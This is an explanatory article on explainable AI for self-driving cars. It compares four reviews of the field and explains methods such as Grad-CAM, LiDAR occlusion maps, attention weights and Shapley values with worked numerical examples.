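# Explainable AI for autonomous driving: what the reviews find about post-hoc and auxiliary explanations

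## What does it mean to explain a self-driving system?

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning systems understandable to people. In autonomous driving, it has developed alongside the neural networks that now do much of the work in a self-driving car. A neural network computes its output using millions of numerical parameters learned from large amounts of data, and an engineer can't find a reason for braking by inspecting them. Researchers therefore build explanation modules, which are components that produce an output, such as a coloured picture, a list of scores or a sentence, meant to show a person why the car did something.

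In *Explanations in Autonomous Driving*, Omeiza, Webb and colleagues (2021) divide the people who want explanations into three groups: end-users, who include pedestrians and cyclists as well as passengers; developers and technicians; and regulators, insurers and accident investigators. They illustrate the investigators' situation with the International Telecommunication Union's "Molly problem", in which an unoccupied self-driving car hits a girl called Molly as she crosses a road alone. There are no witnesses, so most of what anyone learns about the cause will have to come from the vehicle.

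### The driving stack

Most self-driving software is a chain of separately built parts, often called the driving stack. The systematic review *Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) divides the chain into three parts: perception, planning and prediction, and control. Perception turns raw data from cameras, radar and laser scanners into a description of the surroundings: which objects are there, what the signs and lane markings mean, and where the car is. Prediction estimates where other road users will go. Planning works at three levels: a route to the destination, a manoeuvre for the moment (keep going, change lane, stop), and a trajectory that avoids collisions and that the car can physically follow. Control turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands.

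A car is driving down a city street towards a traffic light that has just turned amber. A pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van, and the car brakes.

In a car with a modular stack, perception outputs a labelled box around the pedestrian, with a position and a speed, and a separate entry for the amber light. Prediction adds a forecast that puts the pedestrian in the car's lane a second from now. The planner selects "stop" and plans a trajectory that ends short of the crossing point, and the controller applies the brakes. An engineer can read in the log what each module passed to the next. If perception had mistaken a poster on the van for a person, the false pedestrian would appear there. But perception is usually a neural network, so the engineer can't tell from the log what in the image led it to report a pedestrian.

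An end-to-end driving network removes most of the hand-overs between modules. One network turns sensor data into a trajectory or a command, although Kuznietsov and colleagues point out that developers often keep the control part separate. Training can tune the whole system at once for good driving, and developers don't have to design the interfaces between modules by hand, but errors become harder to trace. In *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) trained a network of this kind. It takes the last four frames from a dashboard camera and measurements of the car's own motion, and outputs an acceleration and a change of course. It produces no explicit label such as "pedestrian" between the frames and the acceleration. Newer vision-language-action models output text along with the trajectory, which creates other problems.

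### Four explanations of one braking

Suppose an end-to-end network did the braking, and a passenger asks why. The answer could be a heat map, a copy of the camera image with colour over the regions that some method scores as influential. Red might cover the pedestrian's legs and the front edge of the van, with a fainter patch on the traffic light. Many of these methods work backwards from the output, using gradients (measures of how much a small change in each part of the input would shift the output). The map shows which regions scored as influential, but not whether the van mattered because it was an obstacle, because it hid the pavement, or for some other reason.

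Importance scores suit a system with named inputs, such as a planner. A table for the braking might give 0.55 to the distance of the pedestrian, 0.25 to the colour of the light, 0.15 to the car's speed and 0.05 to the gap beside the van. These scores are the same sort of claim as the heat map, although they look more exact. Kuznietsov and colleagues warn against treating importance as causation in either form.

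A counterfactual explanation describes what the car would have done had something been different. Suppose a car brakes for an amber light with a pedestrian ahead. An engineer can edit the pedestrian out of the video and run the network again. If the car now drives on, the pedestrian made the difference. If it brakes just as hard, something else was enough to stop it, probably the amber light. But if the pedestrian and the light were each enough alone, the car will still brake when only one of them is changed, and an engineer who tries only one edit at a time will wrongly conclude that neither mattered. A third run, with the pedestrian gone and the light green, is needed to show that they did.

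An explanation can also be a sentence, such as "The car slows down because a pedestrian is crossing." Of the four kinds, this is the easiest for a passenger to understand, but also the easiest to produce without examining the network.

Omeiza and colleagues distinguish four questions a person might ask a self-driving system: "why did you do X?", "why did you not do Y?", "what would you do if Z?" and "what are you doing?", which can be answered without giving a cause. Heat maps, scores and sentences of the kind described above answer the "why" question. In a representative set of driving papers that Omeiza and colleagues tabulated in 2021, explanations that answered "why not" or "what if" questions were rare.

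### Interpretable, explainable, justifiable, traceable

Researchers often use these words as if they were interchangeable. Kuznietsov and colleagues object to the habit and give each a definition.

A system is *interpretable* if it is simple enough for a reasonably experienced user to understand both its output and the causal process that leads from input to output. A rule such as "brake if a pedestrian's predicted path enters the lane within two seconds" is interpretable. Interpretability is a property of the system itself and does not depend on having a module that explains it.

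A system is *explainable* if its output comes with a second output that has the syntactic form of an explanation. The second output should communicate how the system arrived at its result, but explainability "may not accurately reflect the causal chain that produced the output". For example, a module could print "because a pedestrian is crossing" whenever the car brakes and any person is in view. Its output would satisfy the formal part of the definition, and on many city streets it would often be correct by luck.

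A decision is *justifiable* if someone can say why it was good, without necessarily saying how the system computed it. Braking when a person is in the road is justifiable even if the network responded to a shadow. What counts as good depends on the application and the ethical framework the designers adopt, so the judgement comes from outside the network.

A system is *traceable* if an external auditor can follow the causal chain of its decision process from input to output. A single black box anywhere in that process makes the system untraceable. Even a system made entirely of readable parts can be untraceable if it is too big for anyone to follow.

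By these definitions, an end-to-end network with a sentence generator attached can be explainable, and its braking in front of the pedestrian justifiable, even though the system is neither interpretable nor traceable. This is common among driving models, so the word "explainable" in a paper's title implies less about the model than readers might expect.

Other authors define these terms differently. Omeiza and colleagues count as an explanation any information presented intelligibly as a reason, or part of a reason, for an outcome, and they call a system explainable if it can support giving one. This definition is looser still, because information can be presented as a reason without reflecting what happened inside the model. For them, whether a model is interpretable depends on the audience, which they take to be mostly developers; they do not expect laypeople to understand an interpretable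 model quickly. Zablocki (2025), in slides for a talk on explaining self-driving cars, instead calls explanations interpretable if they are "understandable by humans". A heat map can be interpretable in that sense while the network behind it remains opaque.

### Three things "post-hoc" can mean

"Post-hoc" is worse, because authors disagree about what the explanation comes after.

Researchers use "post-hoc" in different senses. For Zablocki and colleagues, a post-hoc method explains a black-box driving model that has already been built, and the alternative is to design a transparent model. Kuznietsov and colleagues define the term by when the explanation is produced. Their post-hoc methods run after the system has reached a decision, usually with access only to the system, its input and its output. The delay may be a few milliseconds for a dashboard display or weeks for an accident investigator.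 Their ante-hoc methods generate the explanation from the information that the system represents while it decides. Kim and colleagues contrast rationalisations, which justify behaviour "in a post-hoc manner", with introspective explanations, which draw on the system's internal state. In this sense, calling an explanation post-hoc is close to a criticism, because the stated reason may have had nothing to do with the decision.

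The three usually occur together, so confusing them does little visible harm, but they differ in the system that Kim and colleagues built. They trained the driving network first, froze it, and only then trained the sentence generator, so the explainer is post-hoc by order of training. The generator also runs after the decision, because it takes the predicted acceleration and change of course as part of its input. Yet they call two of their three versions introspective, because those versions tie the generator to the image regions on which the driving network put its attention weights (numbers that set how strongly a network draws on each part of its input). The review by Kuznietsov and colleagues lists the work as ante-hoc. That is hard to reconcile with the review's own text, which restricts ante-hoc explanation to systems that represent information at least partly in symbols, such as rules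 or decision trees, because its table marks this system as sub-symbolic, meaning an ordinary neural network.

It is tempting to think that training the explainer together with the driver would settle the matter. The pedestrian and the van show why it need not. Suppose a single network has two outputs, a brake command and a sentence. Engineers train both at once on videos of human driving, to which observers have added written reasons, and the training minimises the sum of two errors:

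total error = driving error + sentence error

In the videos, drivers brake at amber lights, so the brake output comes to depend on the light. Observers tend to mention a pedestrian whenever one is in the road, so the sentence output comes to depend on people. When a pedestrian steps out under an amber light, the car brakes because of the light, but the screen shows "because a pedestrian is crossing". The sentence is a rationalisation, even though one network was trained on both tasks together and produced both outputs at the same instant. Neither term in the training loss penalises a sentence for naming the wrong cause of the braking. Shared layers might bring the two outputs closer together, but this isn't guaranteed.

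Conversely, an engineer who edits the pedestrian out of a recording months after the network was trained is working post-hoc, but she may still find the actual cause of the network's decision. The timing of an explanation and the order of training do not determine whether the explanation is true of the model. From here on, "post-hoc" without further qualification means computed after the decision, as Kuznietsov and colleagues use it.

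### Faithful and plausible

Zablocki calls an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the model's processing. Kuznietsov and colleagues use "faithful" to mean factually correct and contrast it with "plausible", meaning intuitively correct. They worry that a plausible but unfaithful explanation will lead people to rely on a system too much or too little.

Zablocki's wording is the safer of the two, because "factually correct" could refer to facts about the street or about the network. In the example of the two outputs, a pedestrian was crossing, but the sentence is wrong about why the car braked. A passenger has no reason to doubt it, and an engineer who believes it will expect the car to brake for the next pedestrian, even one who steps out under a green light. An explanation can also be faithful and sound absurd, such as "the car braked because of the van's shadow". That might alarm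 a passenger, but the developer needs to know it.

Kim and colleagues report a real example of a plausible reason that appears to be unfaithful. In one of their clips, the car slows down while the driving network's attention is on the vehicle in front. The versions of the generator tied to that attention produced reasons such as "because the car in front is moving slowly", while the version without the tie produced "because it's turning to the right". Most people would accept the second reason, since drivers do slow down for right turns, but it leaves out the vehicle that had the network's attention. This evidence depends on how reliable attention weights are. Kim and colleagues caution that a region with a high weight may have no causal effect on the controller, and they had not applied the filtering step needed to confirm one.

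Kim and colleagues' data also show how little human approval can establish about whether an explanation matches the controller's reasons. They trained the generator on reasons written by online workers, whom they asked to watch the videos and write as a driving instructor would. They acknowledge that these are rationalisations by onlookers, and that nobody can obtain the controller's own reasons to train on. Three judges, who could check an explanation against the road but not against the controller, then rated the generated explanations for 250 video intervals. An explanation counted as correct if at least two judges accepted it. The version with no tie to the driving network scored 64.0%. A loosely tied version, which learned to keep its attention close to the network's, scored 66.0%, and a strictly tied version, which reused the network's attention directly, scored 62.4%. The tied versions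 therefore differed from the untied one by only five and four intervals respectively, well within what chance would produce.

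## Which reviews exist, and how did they choose and sort their papers?

Four technical reviews of explanations for self-driving systems appeared between 2021 and 2024. Because they collect and sort many papers, they can show what is usual in the field, which a single system, such as Kim and colleagues' driving network and sentence generator, cannot. The reviews differ in scope and sometimes give the same method different names, so a count of "post-hoc" methods in one may not match the count in another.

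### Four reviews with different boundaries

Omeiza and colleagues cover perception, localisation (working out where the car is), planning and control, as well as what they call system management, which includes event data recorders and the displays through which a car communicates with people. They also reviewed regulations and technical standards, and when they wrote they knew of no standard for explainability in autonomous driving.

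They describe each method along several dimensions. One is the question the explanation answers, such as "why" or "why not". Another is the explanation's style. It may list how much each input influenced the decision, point to a similar case in the training data, or state how much an input would have to change to alter the outcome. They also note whether a person can ask follow-up questions, whether the method works on any model or only one type, and whether it covers a single decision or the vehicle's whole behaviour. The last dimension is the basis for the design, which can be psychological theory, a user study, or "unvalidated guidelines", meaning the researchers' own experience. Of the 20 works in their table, 12 are based on unvalidated guidelines alone.

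Their main finding is that the table has gaps. For instance, explanations of whole behaviour and methods that work on any model are both rare, which they attribute to the youth of the field. The gaps are even wider than they look from the ticks, because the only two works marked as explaining whole behaviour are mainly about robot planning, and the only two that answer "why not" questions have the same first author, Omeiza.

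Zablocki, Ben-Younes and colleagues (2021) take a much narrower scope in *Explainability of deep vision-based autonomous driving systems*. They concentrate on networks that drive from visual input and that learned by imitating recordings of human drivers, a training method called behaviour cloning. They distinguish explaining a finished network from designing a transparent one. They split the methods for finished networks into local ones, which explain one decision, and global ones, which try to explain the whole model. They group the networks designed to be transparent by whether the readable part is at the input, in the intermediate layers or at the output.

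For most families of methods, they describe the general research on explainable AI first and its use in driving second, which lets them see what driving research lacks. They knew of no driving research that used model translation, in which researchers train a readable model to imitate a whole network, and found only one example of work on a driving network's internal representations. They conclude that driving researchers have hardly used many established methods, largely because of the kind of data involved. A bank's model might have an input called "income", which an engineer can raise or lower to see whether the applicant now gets the loan. A driving video has millions of pixel values, none of which means anything alone. A search for the smallest change that would make the car stop tends to find noise that no person can see.

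Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues (2021) also cover the whole vehicle in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving*, a review they later revised and extended. They ask why explanations are necessary, how industrial priorities shape the research, and what regulators require. They sort the literature under five headings: vision, reinforcement and imitation learning, decision trees, logic, and user studies. These headings can overlap, since a user study is a research method and a decision tree is a kind of model. Their table lists the task, algorithm, type of explanation and intended audience for 38 studies, of which 32 involve a visual explanation. This fits their observation that research concentrates on explaining what the car perceives.

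They use "explainable" and "interpretable" interchangeably. Their definition of explainable autonomous driving includes an acceptable level of safety and obedience to all traffic rules, so a car that ran a red light would not count as explainable even if it explained perfectly why it did so.

Kuznietsov and colleagues cover both modular stacks and end-to-end networks, but include only research motivated by safety or trust. They report that researchers have studied control much less than perception and planning, and laser scanners and combinations of sensors much less than cameras. Many studies address end-to-end networks, but most of these produce auxiliary explanations (defined below). The reviewers also found few general schemes for building explanations into a vehicle, and propose their own, SafeX.

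### A search that others can repeat

A review is systematic when its authors describe their questions, search and selection rules in enough detail for someone else to repeat the work. This makes it harder to overlook a line of research or leave out papers that don't suit the argument. Of the four reviews, only Kuznietsov and colleagues publish such a procedure. They call the survey by Omeiza and colleagues "neither reproducible nor complete", and say that Atakishiyev and colleagues describe their search too briefly to repeat. Zablocki and colleagues describe no search procedure.

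Kuznietsov and colleagues' first research question was which explanation methods address safety or trustworthiness, and what those methods contribute. Their second was what general frameworks exist for combining explanations with autonomous driving. Between 22 and 26 September 2023, they searched titles, abstracts and authors' keywords in the scholarly databases Scopus, Web of Science and IEEE Xplore.

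The queries were nested, so each one searched within the results of the one before. For the first question, a paper had to match all of the following:

- a word for explanation: "expla\*", "interp\*" or "XAI", where the asterisk stands for any ending;
- a term for self-driving, such as "auto\*" together with "driv\*", "vehicle\*" or "car\*";
- "safe\*" or "trust\*";
- a term for part of the driving stack, such as "object detection", "prediction", "plan\*" or "control\*".

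Suppose one abstract describes an interpretable pedestrian detector for safer autonomous vehicles and mentions object detection. It would pass all four levels. Another abstract describes a picture that explains how a self-driving network controls its steering, but has no word beginning with "safe" or "trust". It would be excluded at the third level, even if it describes the more useful method. Wildcards also let in irrelevant papers, because "interp\*" matches "interpolation" as well as "interpretable", so someone has to read the results and remove the papers that don't belong.

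The database search for the first question returned 434 records, 256 after the team removed duplicates. The search for the second question, on frameworks, returned 17. The team then applied the same rules twice, the second time to the full texts. They kept a paper only if it was motivated at least partly by a need for safer or more trustworthy technology and proposed something concrete, such as a system, algorithm or framework. They then rejected any that made no attempt at explanation, were mainly about something other than autonomous driving, or did not deal with perception, prediction, planning or control. This left 84 publications.

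Anyone can rerun those queries, but the later steps need judgement. Two readers could disagree about whether a paper's opening remarks on road safety amount to a motive, and the team does not report how many people judged each paper or how often they differed. A documented search also doesn't guarantee that the reviewers are neutral about what they find. They single out three surrogate methods for avoiding a popular scoring technique and including substantial user studies. Gyevnar, one of the review's two lead authors, is also first author of the paper on one of them, though the praise may be deserved.

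### The five categories

Kuznietsov and colleagues sort the methods they found into five categories, which they derived from the papers. Zablocki and colleagues had started from a list of general techniques.

An algorithm is **interpretable by design** when its structure shows how its inputs lead to its outputs. For example, Chaghazardi and colleagues built a traffic-sign classifier that extracts features such as colour and shape, then learns a human-readable logical rule over them. The classifier also withstood adversarial attacks (inputs altered to fool it) better than the methods it was compared with.

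An **interpretable surrogate model** is a readable model that approximates a black box to help explain it. Ponn and colleagues studied when a camera-based object detector does well or badly. They trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict the detector's score from descriptions of the surroundings. They then calculated Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the inputs. An engineer can learn from these values which conditions seem to affect detection, if the forest imitates the detector well.

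**Interpretable monitoring.** A readable model checks the output of the driving software so that the vehicle is safer in use. Hacker and colleagues' monitor for traffic-sign recognition includes a heat map that it makes by covering parts of the image and noting how the output changes. For each kind of sign, the monitor also has a heat map that the engineers computed beforehand. It compares the two maps, position by position, with the ordinary formula for distance:

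distance = √(sum of (live value − stored value)²)

A small distance means the network is responding to roughly the usual parts of the sign. A large distance warns that something, such as a sticker or a reflection, may have affected the network. Passengers don't have to look at the map.

**Auxiliary explanations** are extra information, created as the algorithm runs, about how it reached its output. For example, Saravanarajan and colleagues studied a network that labels every part of a street image as road, car and so on, and added artificial haze to the images. They applied Grad-CAM, which makes heat maps from a network's activity and gradients, to four of the network's layers and got one heat map for each. Auxiliary explanations also include attention weights, sentences, and intermediate outputs such as an overhead map of the surroundings.

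**Interpretable safety validation.** Before a vehicle goes on the road, a readable algorithm tests it by generating difficult behaviour by other road users. Corso and Kochenderfer looked for likely failures and described them in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time, such as "the pedestrian speeds up within two seconds of stepping off the kerb". According to Atakishiyev and colleagues, the test scenarios were a pedestrian crossing and a left turn across traffic, and the method evolved its statements by genetic programming, a trial-and-error search modelled on natural selection.

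These categories are based on several different criteria. "Interpretable by design" refers to how the decision-making model is built, "surrogate" to how the explanation is obtained, and "monitoring" and "validation" to what the explanation is for. The same technique can therefore fall under more than one category, and heat maps and attention maps appear in all five. Yoneda and colleagues, for example, trained an ordinary neural network to recognise sun glare and used Grad-CAM to locate it. Kuznietsov and colleagues list this work as interpretable by design, but they put most other uses of Grad-CAM under auxiliary explanations. The number of papers in the auxiliary category therefore doesn't show how many papers use heat maps.

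### One attention map, four labels

All four reviews discuss an end-to-end network that Cultrera and colleagues built to steer a car in CARLA, a driving simulator. Its attention mechanism gives a weight to each of a set of boxes on the camera image, and the network then uses the weighted contents to predict a steering angle. Colouring the boxes by weight produces an attention map.

| Review | What it covers | Can others repeat the search? | How it sorts methods | Where it puts the attention map |
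|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omeiza and colleagues | Whole vehicle, standards, people who need explanations | No | Many dimensions, several labels per method | "Why" explanation by input influence, for one decision and one type of model |
| Zablocki and colleagues | Vision-based networks that imitate human drivers | No | Explained after training, or designed to be explainable | Designed to be explainable |
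| Atakishiyev and colleagues | Whole vehicle, regulation | No | Type of explanation and technique | Visual, for developers; under reinforcement and imitation learning |
| Kuznietsov and colleagues | Modular and end-to-end systems, where safety or trust is a motive | Yes, apart from the judgement in screening | Five categories, plus stage, form and scope | Auxiliary and post-hoc |

Most of these labels are compatible, since a map can be visual, concern one decision and show the influence of inputs. However, Zablocki and colleagues and Kuznietsov and colleagues disagree about whether the map is post-hoc. Zablocki and colleagues count it as part of an interpretable design because the builders put the readable part into the network from the start. Kuznietsov and colleagues call it post-hoc, even though its weights come before the decision, because their rule is that ante-hoc explanation requires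 symbols.

Besides the sentence generator by Kim and colleagues, they make an exception to that rule for an attention map by Mori and colleagues. They list the map as ante-hoc in the same table, although it is also part of an ordinary neural network that drives, and they don't say what sets it apart. Zablocki and colleagues, who classify by the order of training, call Kim and colleagues' generator "akin to a post-hoc explanation system". The two reviews thus give opposite labels to both the generator and Cultrera and colleagues' map, so adding up their "post-hoc" papers would produce a number with no clear meaning.

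Although Zablocki and colleagues put attention maps among the interpretable designs, they still doubt that engineers or legal institutions can rely on them.

### What the selection leaves out

The filter on "safe" and "trust" may have removed some of the best-known work, because it would exclude a paper on explaining a driving network if the abstract mentioned neither safety nor trust. Bojarski and colleagues' VisualBackProp marks the pixels that contribute most to a network's steering. Kim and Canny masked regions of an attention map to find out which ones affected the output. The three earlier reviews discuss both methods, but Kuznietsov and colleagues categorize neither. They include Zemni and colleagues' 2022 method for generating altered street scenes, but not STEEX, the earlier method it extends. They do not explain these absences.

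The rule that a paper must propose something concrete excludes studies that only test someone else's explanations, even if they find problems. Tests from outside driving don't qualify either, even when they are relevant. The collection therefore consists mostly of papers in which researchers present their own methods. When Kuznietsov and colleagues warn that attention weights and heat maps can be wrong, they cite studies that do not appear in their tables of methods. A large number of papers on a technique shows that researchers use it, but is only weak evidence that it works.

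The rule also excludes experiments that only measure how people respond to explanations, which Omeiza and colleagues and Atakishiyev and colleagues do include. Kuznietsov and colleagues also chose not to consider language systems for interacting with users, although their review includes a few. As a result, it covers how engineers produce explanations much more fully than how passengers use them.

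Company practice is harder to study. The databases contain only publications, so they omit any tool that a manufacturer uses to debug its cars but never describes in public, along with that tool's failures. Publishing may not be in a company's interest. Zablocki and colleagues, who all worked at the research lab of the car-parts supplier Valeo, point out that firms could lose a competitive advantage if they had to disclose their data or models. Nobody can tell from the published papers whether the most common methods in research are also the most common in production vehicles.

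The search also ended in September 2023. Kuznietsov and colleagues note that generative methods, which produce new text or images, were not prominent among the papers they found, although their search did not exclude them. They thought systems that combine sensing, control and language might one day explain themselves, but considered this unproven. Vision-language-action models are such systems, so the review's figures date from a time when driving systems that produce their own explanations had barely appeared.

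## How are explanations attached to perception, prediction, planning and control modules?

Researchers can attach an explanation module to one part of a modular stack, but the explanation then covers only that part. For example, if the perception module misclassifies a poster as a pedestrian, an explainer attached to the planner may correctly show that the planner braked because a pedestrian was detected. An engineer needs another explainer, attached to the perception module, to find the mistake.

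Explanation methods also differ in how much access they need to a module. Grad-CAM and attention weights come from inside a neural network, so an engineer can use them only with access to the network's internal values. Other methods alter a module's inputs and record the outputs, which works even if a supplier keeps the module's internals secret. The table includes CEMA, which explains a planner's choice by simulating other ways the scene could have unfolded.

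| Method | Usual module | Where it connects | What it reads | What it returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Perception | Inside the network, usually near the end of its image-processing layers | Internal activity and gradients | A coarse heat map |
| Perturbation map | Perception | At the input and output | Outputs for many altered inputs | A heat map over pixels or laser points |
| Attention weights | Prediction and planning | Inside the network, at an attention layer | Weights from the run itself | A weight for each road user or moment |
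| Shapley values | Planning | At the input and output | Outputs for combinations of inputs | A share of the result for each input |
| Decision-tree surrogate | Planning | Beside the planner | Recorded situations and actions | The conditions that lead to an action |
| CEMA | Planning | Beside the planner, with a traffic simulator | The recorded scene and simulated alternatives | Ranked causes, put into a sentence |
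| Clustering | Control | At the controller's output | Its response over time | A group of similar responses |

### Perception: Grad-CAM

A convolutional neural network slides small filters across an image. Each filter produces an activation map, a grid of numbers that are high wherever the filter's pattern occurs. Filters in the first layers respond to edges and colours, and filters in later layers respond to larger patterns, such as parts of objects. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) take their heat map from the last convolutional layer. They expect its filters to respond to meaningful parts, and its grids still preserve rough positions, which later layers lose.

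The engineer first chooses the output to explain, for instance the network's score for "pedestrian". Grad-CAM then computes the gradient of that score with respect to every cell of every activation map, which measures how much the score would change if the activity in that cell rose slightly. Averaging the gradients over a whole map gives the map a single weight:

weight of a map = (sum of the gradients in all its cells) ÷ (number of cells)

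The heat map is a weighted sum of the activation maps, with negative values set to zero:

heat map = max(0, sum of (weight × activation map))

For example, a small network's last layer might have two activation maps, each two cells by two. If the gradients of the pedestrian score with respect to map 1 are 0.8, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, their average is 0.5, so activity in that map tends to raise the score. If the gradients for map 2 are −0.5, −0.1, −0.2 and 0, their average is −0.2, so activity there tends to lower it.

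| Cell | Map 1 | Map 2 | 0.5 × map 1 | −0.2 × map 2 | Sum | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Top right | 0 | 3 | 0 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.2 | −0.2 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The top right cell has the highest activity in either map, but it counts against a pedestrian, so the finished picture leaves it as blank as a patch of empty sky. Selvaraju and colleagues remove negative values to show only what supports the chosen class, since negative regions probably belong to some other class. When they kept the negative values, the maps sometimes highlighted more than the object.

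That is reasonable for labelling photographs, but an engineer investigating a missed pedestrian wants to know what lowered the score. Selvaraju and colleagues offer a variant that shows this by reversing the sign of the gradients. In the example, the weights become −0.5 and 0.2, and the heat map shows 0.6 at the top right, 0.2 at the bottom left and zero elsewhere. They call the result a counterfactual explanation, although the method doesn't alter the image or run the network again.

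Averaging also loses information. If the gradients are +1 in half the cells of a map and −1 in the other half, the weight is zero and the map adds nothing to the picture, however active it was. The picture is also coarse. In the two image classifiers that Selvaraju and colleagues use as examples, it starts as a grid of 14 by 14 cells, which software stretches to the size of the image, so a distant pedestrian may take up only a cell or two.

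Grad-CAM takes little computation: one forward pass and part of a backward pass through the network, with no retraining. Developers can use it to look for shortcuts that a network has learned. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish doctors from nurses in photographs, and the heat maps highlighted faces and hairstyles. Men appeared in 78% of the training images of doctors, and women in 93% of those of nurses. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses while keeping the number of images per class the same, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. Balancing the data might have helped regardless of what the maps showed, but the researchers used the maps to identify the problem.

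According to Kuznietsov and colleagues, Nowak and colleagues used heat maps to identify spurious detections in a driver-assistance system that finds bus chargers, then altered the training data to make the detector more robust. A heat map explains only one image, so other groups have built tools for studying many images at once. ScrutinAI, by Haedecke and colleagues, lets a developer combine a detector's results with descriptions of the images, such as which parts of a pedestrian's body are visible. The developer might then find that the detector often misses people whose legs are hidden.

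### Perception: removing parts of the input

Another way to make a heat map is to hide part of the input and see whether the output changes. This needs no gradients, which helps with LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses and produces a 3D point cloud. Schinagl, Krispel and colleagues (2022), in *OccAM's Laser*, point out that some LiDAR detectors prepare the points in a step that gradients cannot pass through. Their method treats the detector as a black box. It takes a point cloud and one detected object, such as a car, and scores every laser point.

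They divide the space into 20 cm cubes and keep or remove all the points in a cube together, because removing one point at a time would hardly ever change the detector's output, and testing useful combinations of points would take an enormous number of runs. They argue that this resembles ordinary traffic, in which one object often hides part of another. They randomly shift and rotate the grid for each run, so different points share a cube each time, and the scores can still differ from point to point.

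A car 10 m away fills about four times as many cubes as one 50 m away, so a removal rate that barely affects the near car would erase the far one. Schinagl and colleagues therefore keep a larger share of the cubes at long range. At 25 m they keep each cube with a probability of 0.15, so the detector usually receives only a small fraction of the original points.

After each run, the method measures how well the detector still found the car. The similarity is zero if no overlapping detection of the same class remains. Otherwise it is a product:

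similarity = confidence × position match × size match × direction match

Suppose the detector still reports the car with a confidence of 0.8. The box's centre has moved by 20 cm, which gives a position match of 0.8. The size match is 0.9, and the box has turned by 0.1 radians (about six degrees), which gives a direction match of 0.9. The similarity is then 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 0.52. A laser point's score is the average similarity over all runs that included it.

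A point 25 m away is present in about 450 of 3,000 runs. If the average similarity is 0.5 in those runs and 0.3 overall, the car was easier to detect when that point was there. An irrelevant point would score about 0.3, and a point that made detection harder would score less. Unlike Grad-CAM, this method keeps evidence against the detection, but a reader has to compare each score with the overall average to find it.

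Schinagl and colleagues applied the method mainly to PointPillars, a detector they trained on KITTI, a public driving dataset. For pedestrians, the outline of the head and shoulders mattered most. For cars, it was often the licence plate, which reflects laser light strongly. When they retrained the detector without reflectivity values, the edges of the car became more important. The maps also suggested reasons for errors. In one scene, the detector had misclassified a trailer as a car, and the trailer's licence plate had high scores. In another, it had misclassified a dumpster as a vehicle, apparently because the dumpster's upper rear edge resembled a roof rail. The roof rail is the researchers' interpretation, since the map shows only where the important points are.

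The strangest finding was that the detector sometimes reported objects in boxes that contained no laser points. The maps' high scores fell on gaps in the nearby ground points, which suggests that a detection can depend on what is outside its box.

Explaining one point cloud took about 50 seconds on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card, which is acceptable for studying a recording but far too slow for a moving car. Grad-CAM is faster, but an engineer can't simply use it instead. Selvaraju and colleagues compared it with hiding patches of ordinary photographs and found an average rank correlation of only 0.254, where 1 would mean that both methods ranked the regions identically.

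### Prediction and planning: attention weights

Prediction and planning modules usually work with road users, positions and speeds, so their explainers can score the importance of a cyclist or a moment in time instead of a pixel. Kuznietsov and colleagues found that most auxiliary explanations for these modules use attention weights. Some researchers add an attention layer to a recurrent network, and others use a transformer, which has attention built in.

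A recurrent network reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary, or hidden state. To forecast where a pedestrian will go, it might read her last few positions and make the forecast from the final hidden state, in which all the positions are mixed together. With an attention layer, the network keeps the hidden state from every step, computes a score for each, and turns the scores into weights that add up to one:

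weight of a step = exp(its score) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all steps

The network forecasts from the weighted sum of its hidden states. If the scores for three steps are 2, 1 and 0, the weights are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Researchers may conclude that the network relied mainly on the first step, perhaps the moment when a pedestrian left the kerb.

A transformer compares items, such as road users, directly. Each layer computes a new description of the self-driving car as a weighted mixture of the descriptions of the car and the road users around it. The weights come from the same formula, with scores that measure how well two learned vectors match. Each layer has several attention heads that compute their own weights in parallel, so a transformer with six layers of eight heads has 48 weights from the car to a pedestrian. To show the pedestrian's weight as a single bar, a researcher has to choose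 one layer and head or take some kind of average, and this choice can change how important the pedestrian appears.

The bar is also easy to misread because it shows only the weight, while a road user's contribution is its weight multiplied by its description. For example, if each description is a single number, a pedestrian with a weight of 0.67 and a description of 0.1 contributes 0.067 to the sum, and a van with a weight of 0.24 and a description of 2 contributes 0.48. The van contributes about seven times as much, although its bar is about a third as long.

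The driving papers seldom discuss this. Kochakarn and colleagues represented each moment of a drive as a scene graph, a network of road users and the relations between them. When their system predicts the driver's next action, its final attention layer highlights the objects and moments it weights most heavily. Yu and colleagues used attention with scene graphs and images to classify situations as risky or not. Kuznietsov and colleagues note that Yu and colleagues' paper gives only one example of how the attention makes the result explainable, and no measurements.

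Kuznietsov and colleagues write in their summary that all the auxiliary methods for prediction and planning rely on attention, but they also describe two that do not. Liu and colleagues generate a heat map of the places the car might be heading for, which their planner then uses. The map does not show which parts of the input were influential. Wang and colleagues predict whether a nearby vehicle will change lanes by scoring hand-picked features that people can interpret, and their model also has to obey written rules.

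### Planning: Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the winnings of a team among its players. Applied to a planner, the players are the inputs and the winnings are the output. Suppose a planner gives a number for how strongly it wants to brake. An engineer runs it on four versions of a scene:

| Pedestrian in the road | Amber light | Braking |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.1 |
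| Yes | No | 0.6 |
| No | Yes | 0.3 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.9 |

Braking is 0.8 higher with both the pedestrian and the light present than with neither. The pedestrian's share of that increase depends on the order in which the engineer adds the two. If the engineer adds the pedestrian first, braking rises by 0.5, from 0.1 to 0.6. If the light is already there, adding the pedestrian raises braking by 0.6, from 0.3 to 0.9. The pedestrian's Shapley value is the average of these two increases, 0.55. For the light, the increases are 0.2 and 0.3, which average 0.25. The two Shapley values add up to the full 0.8.

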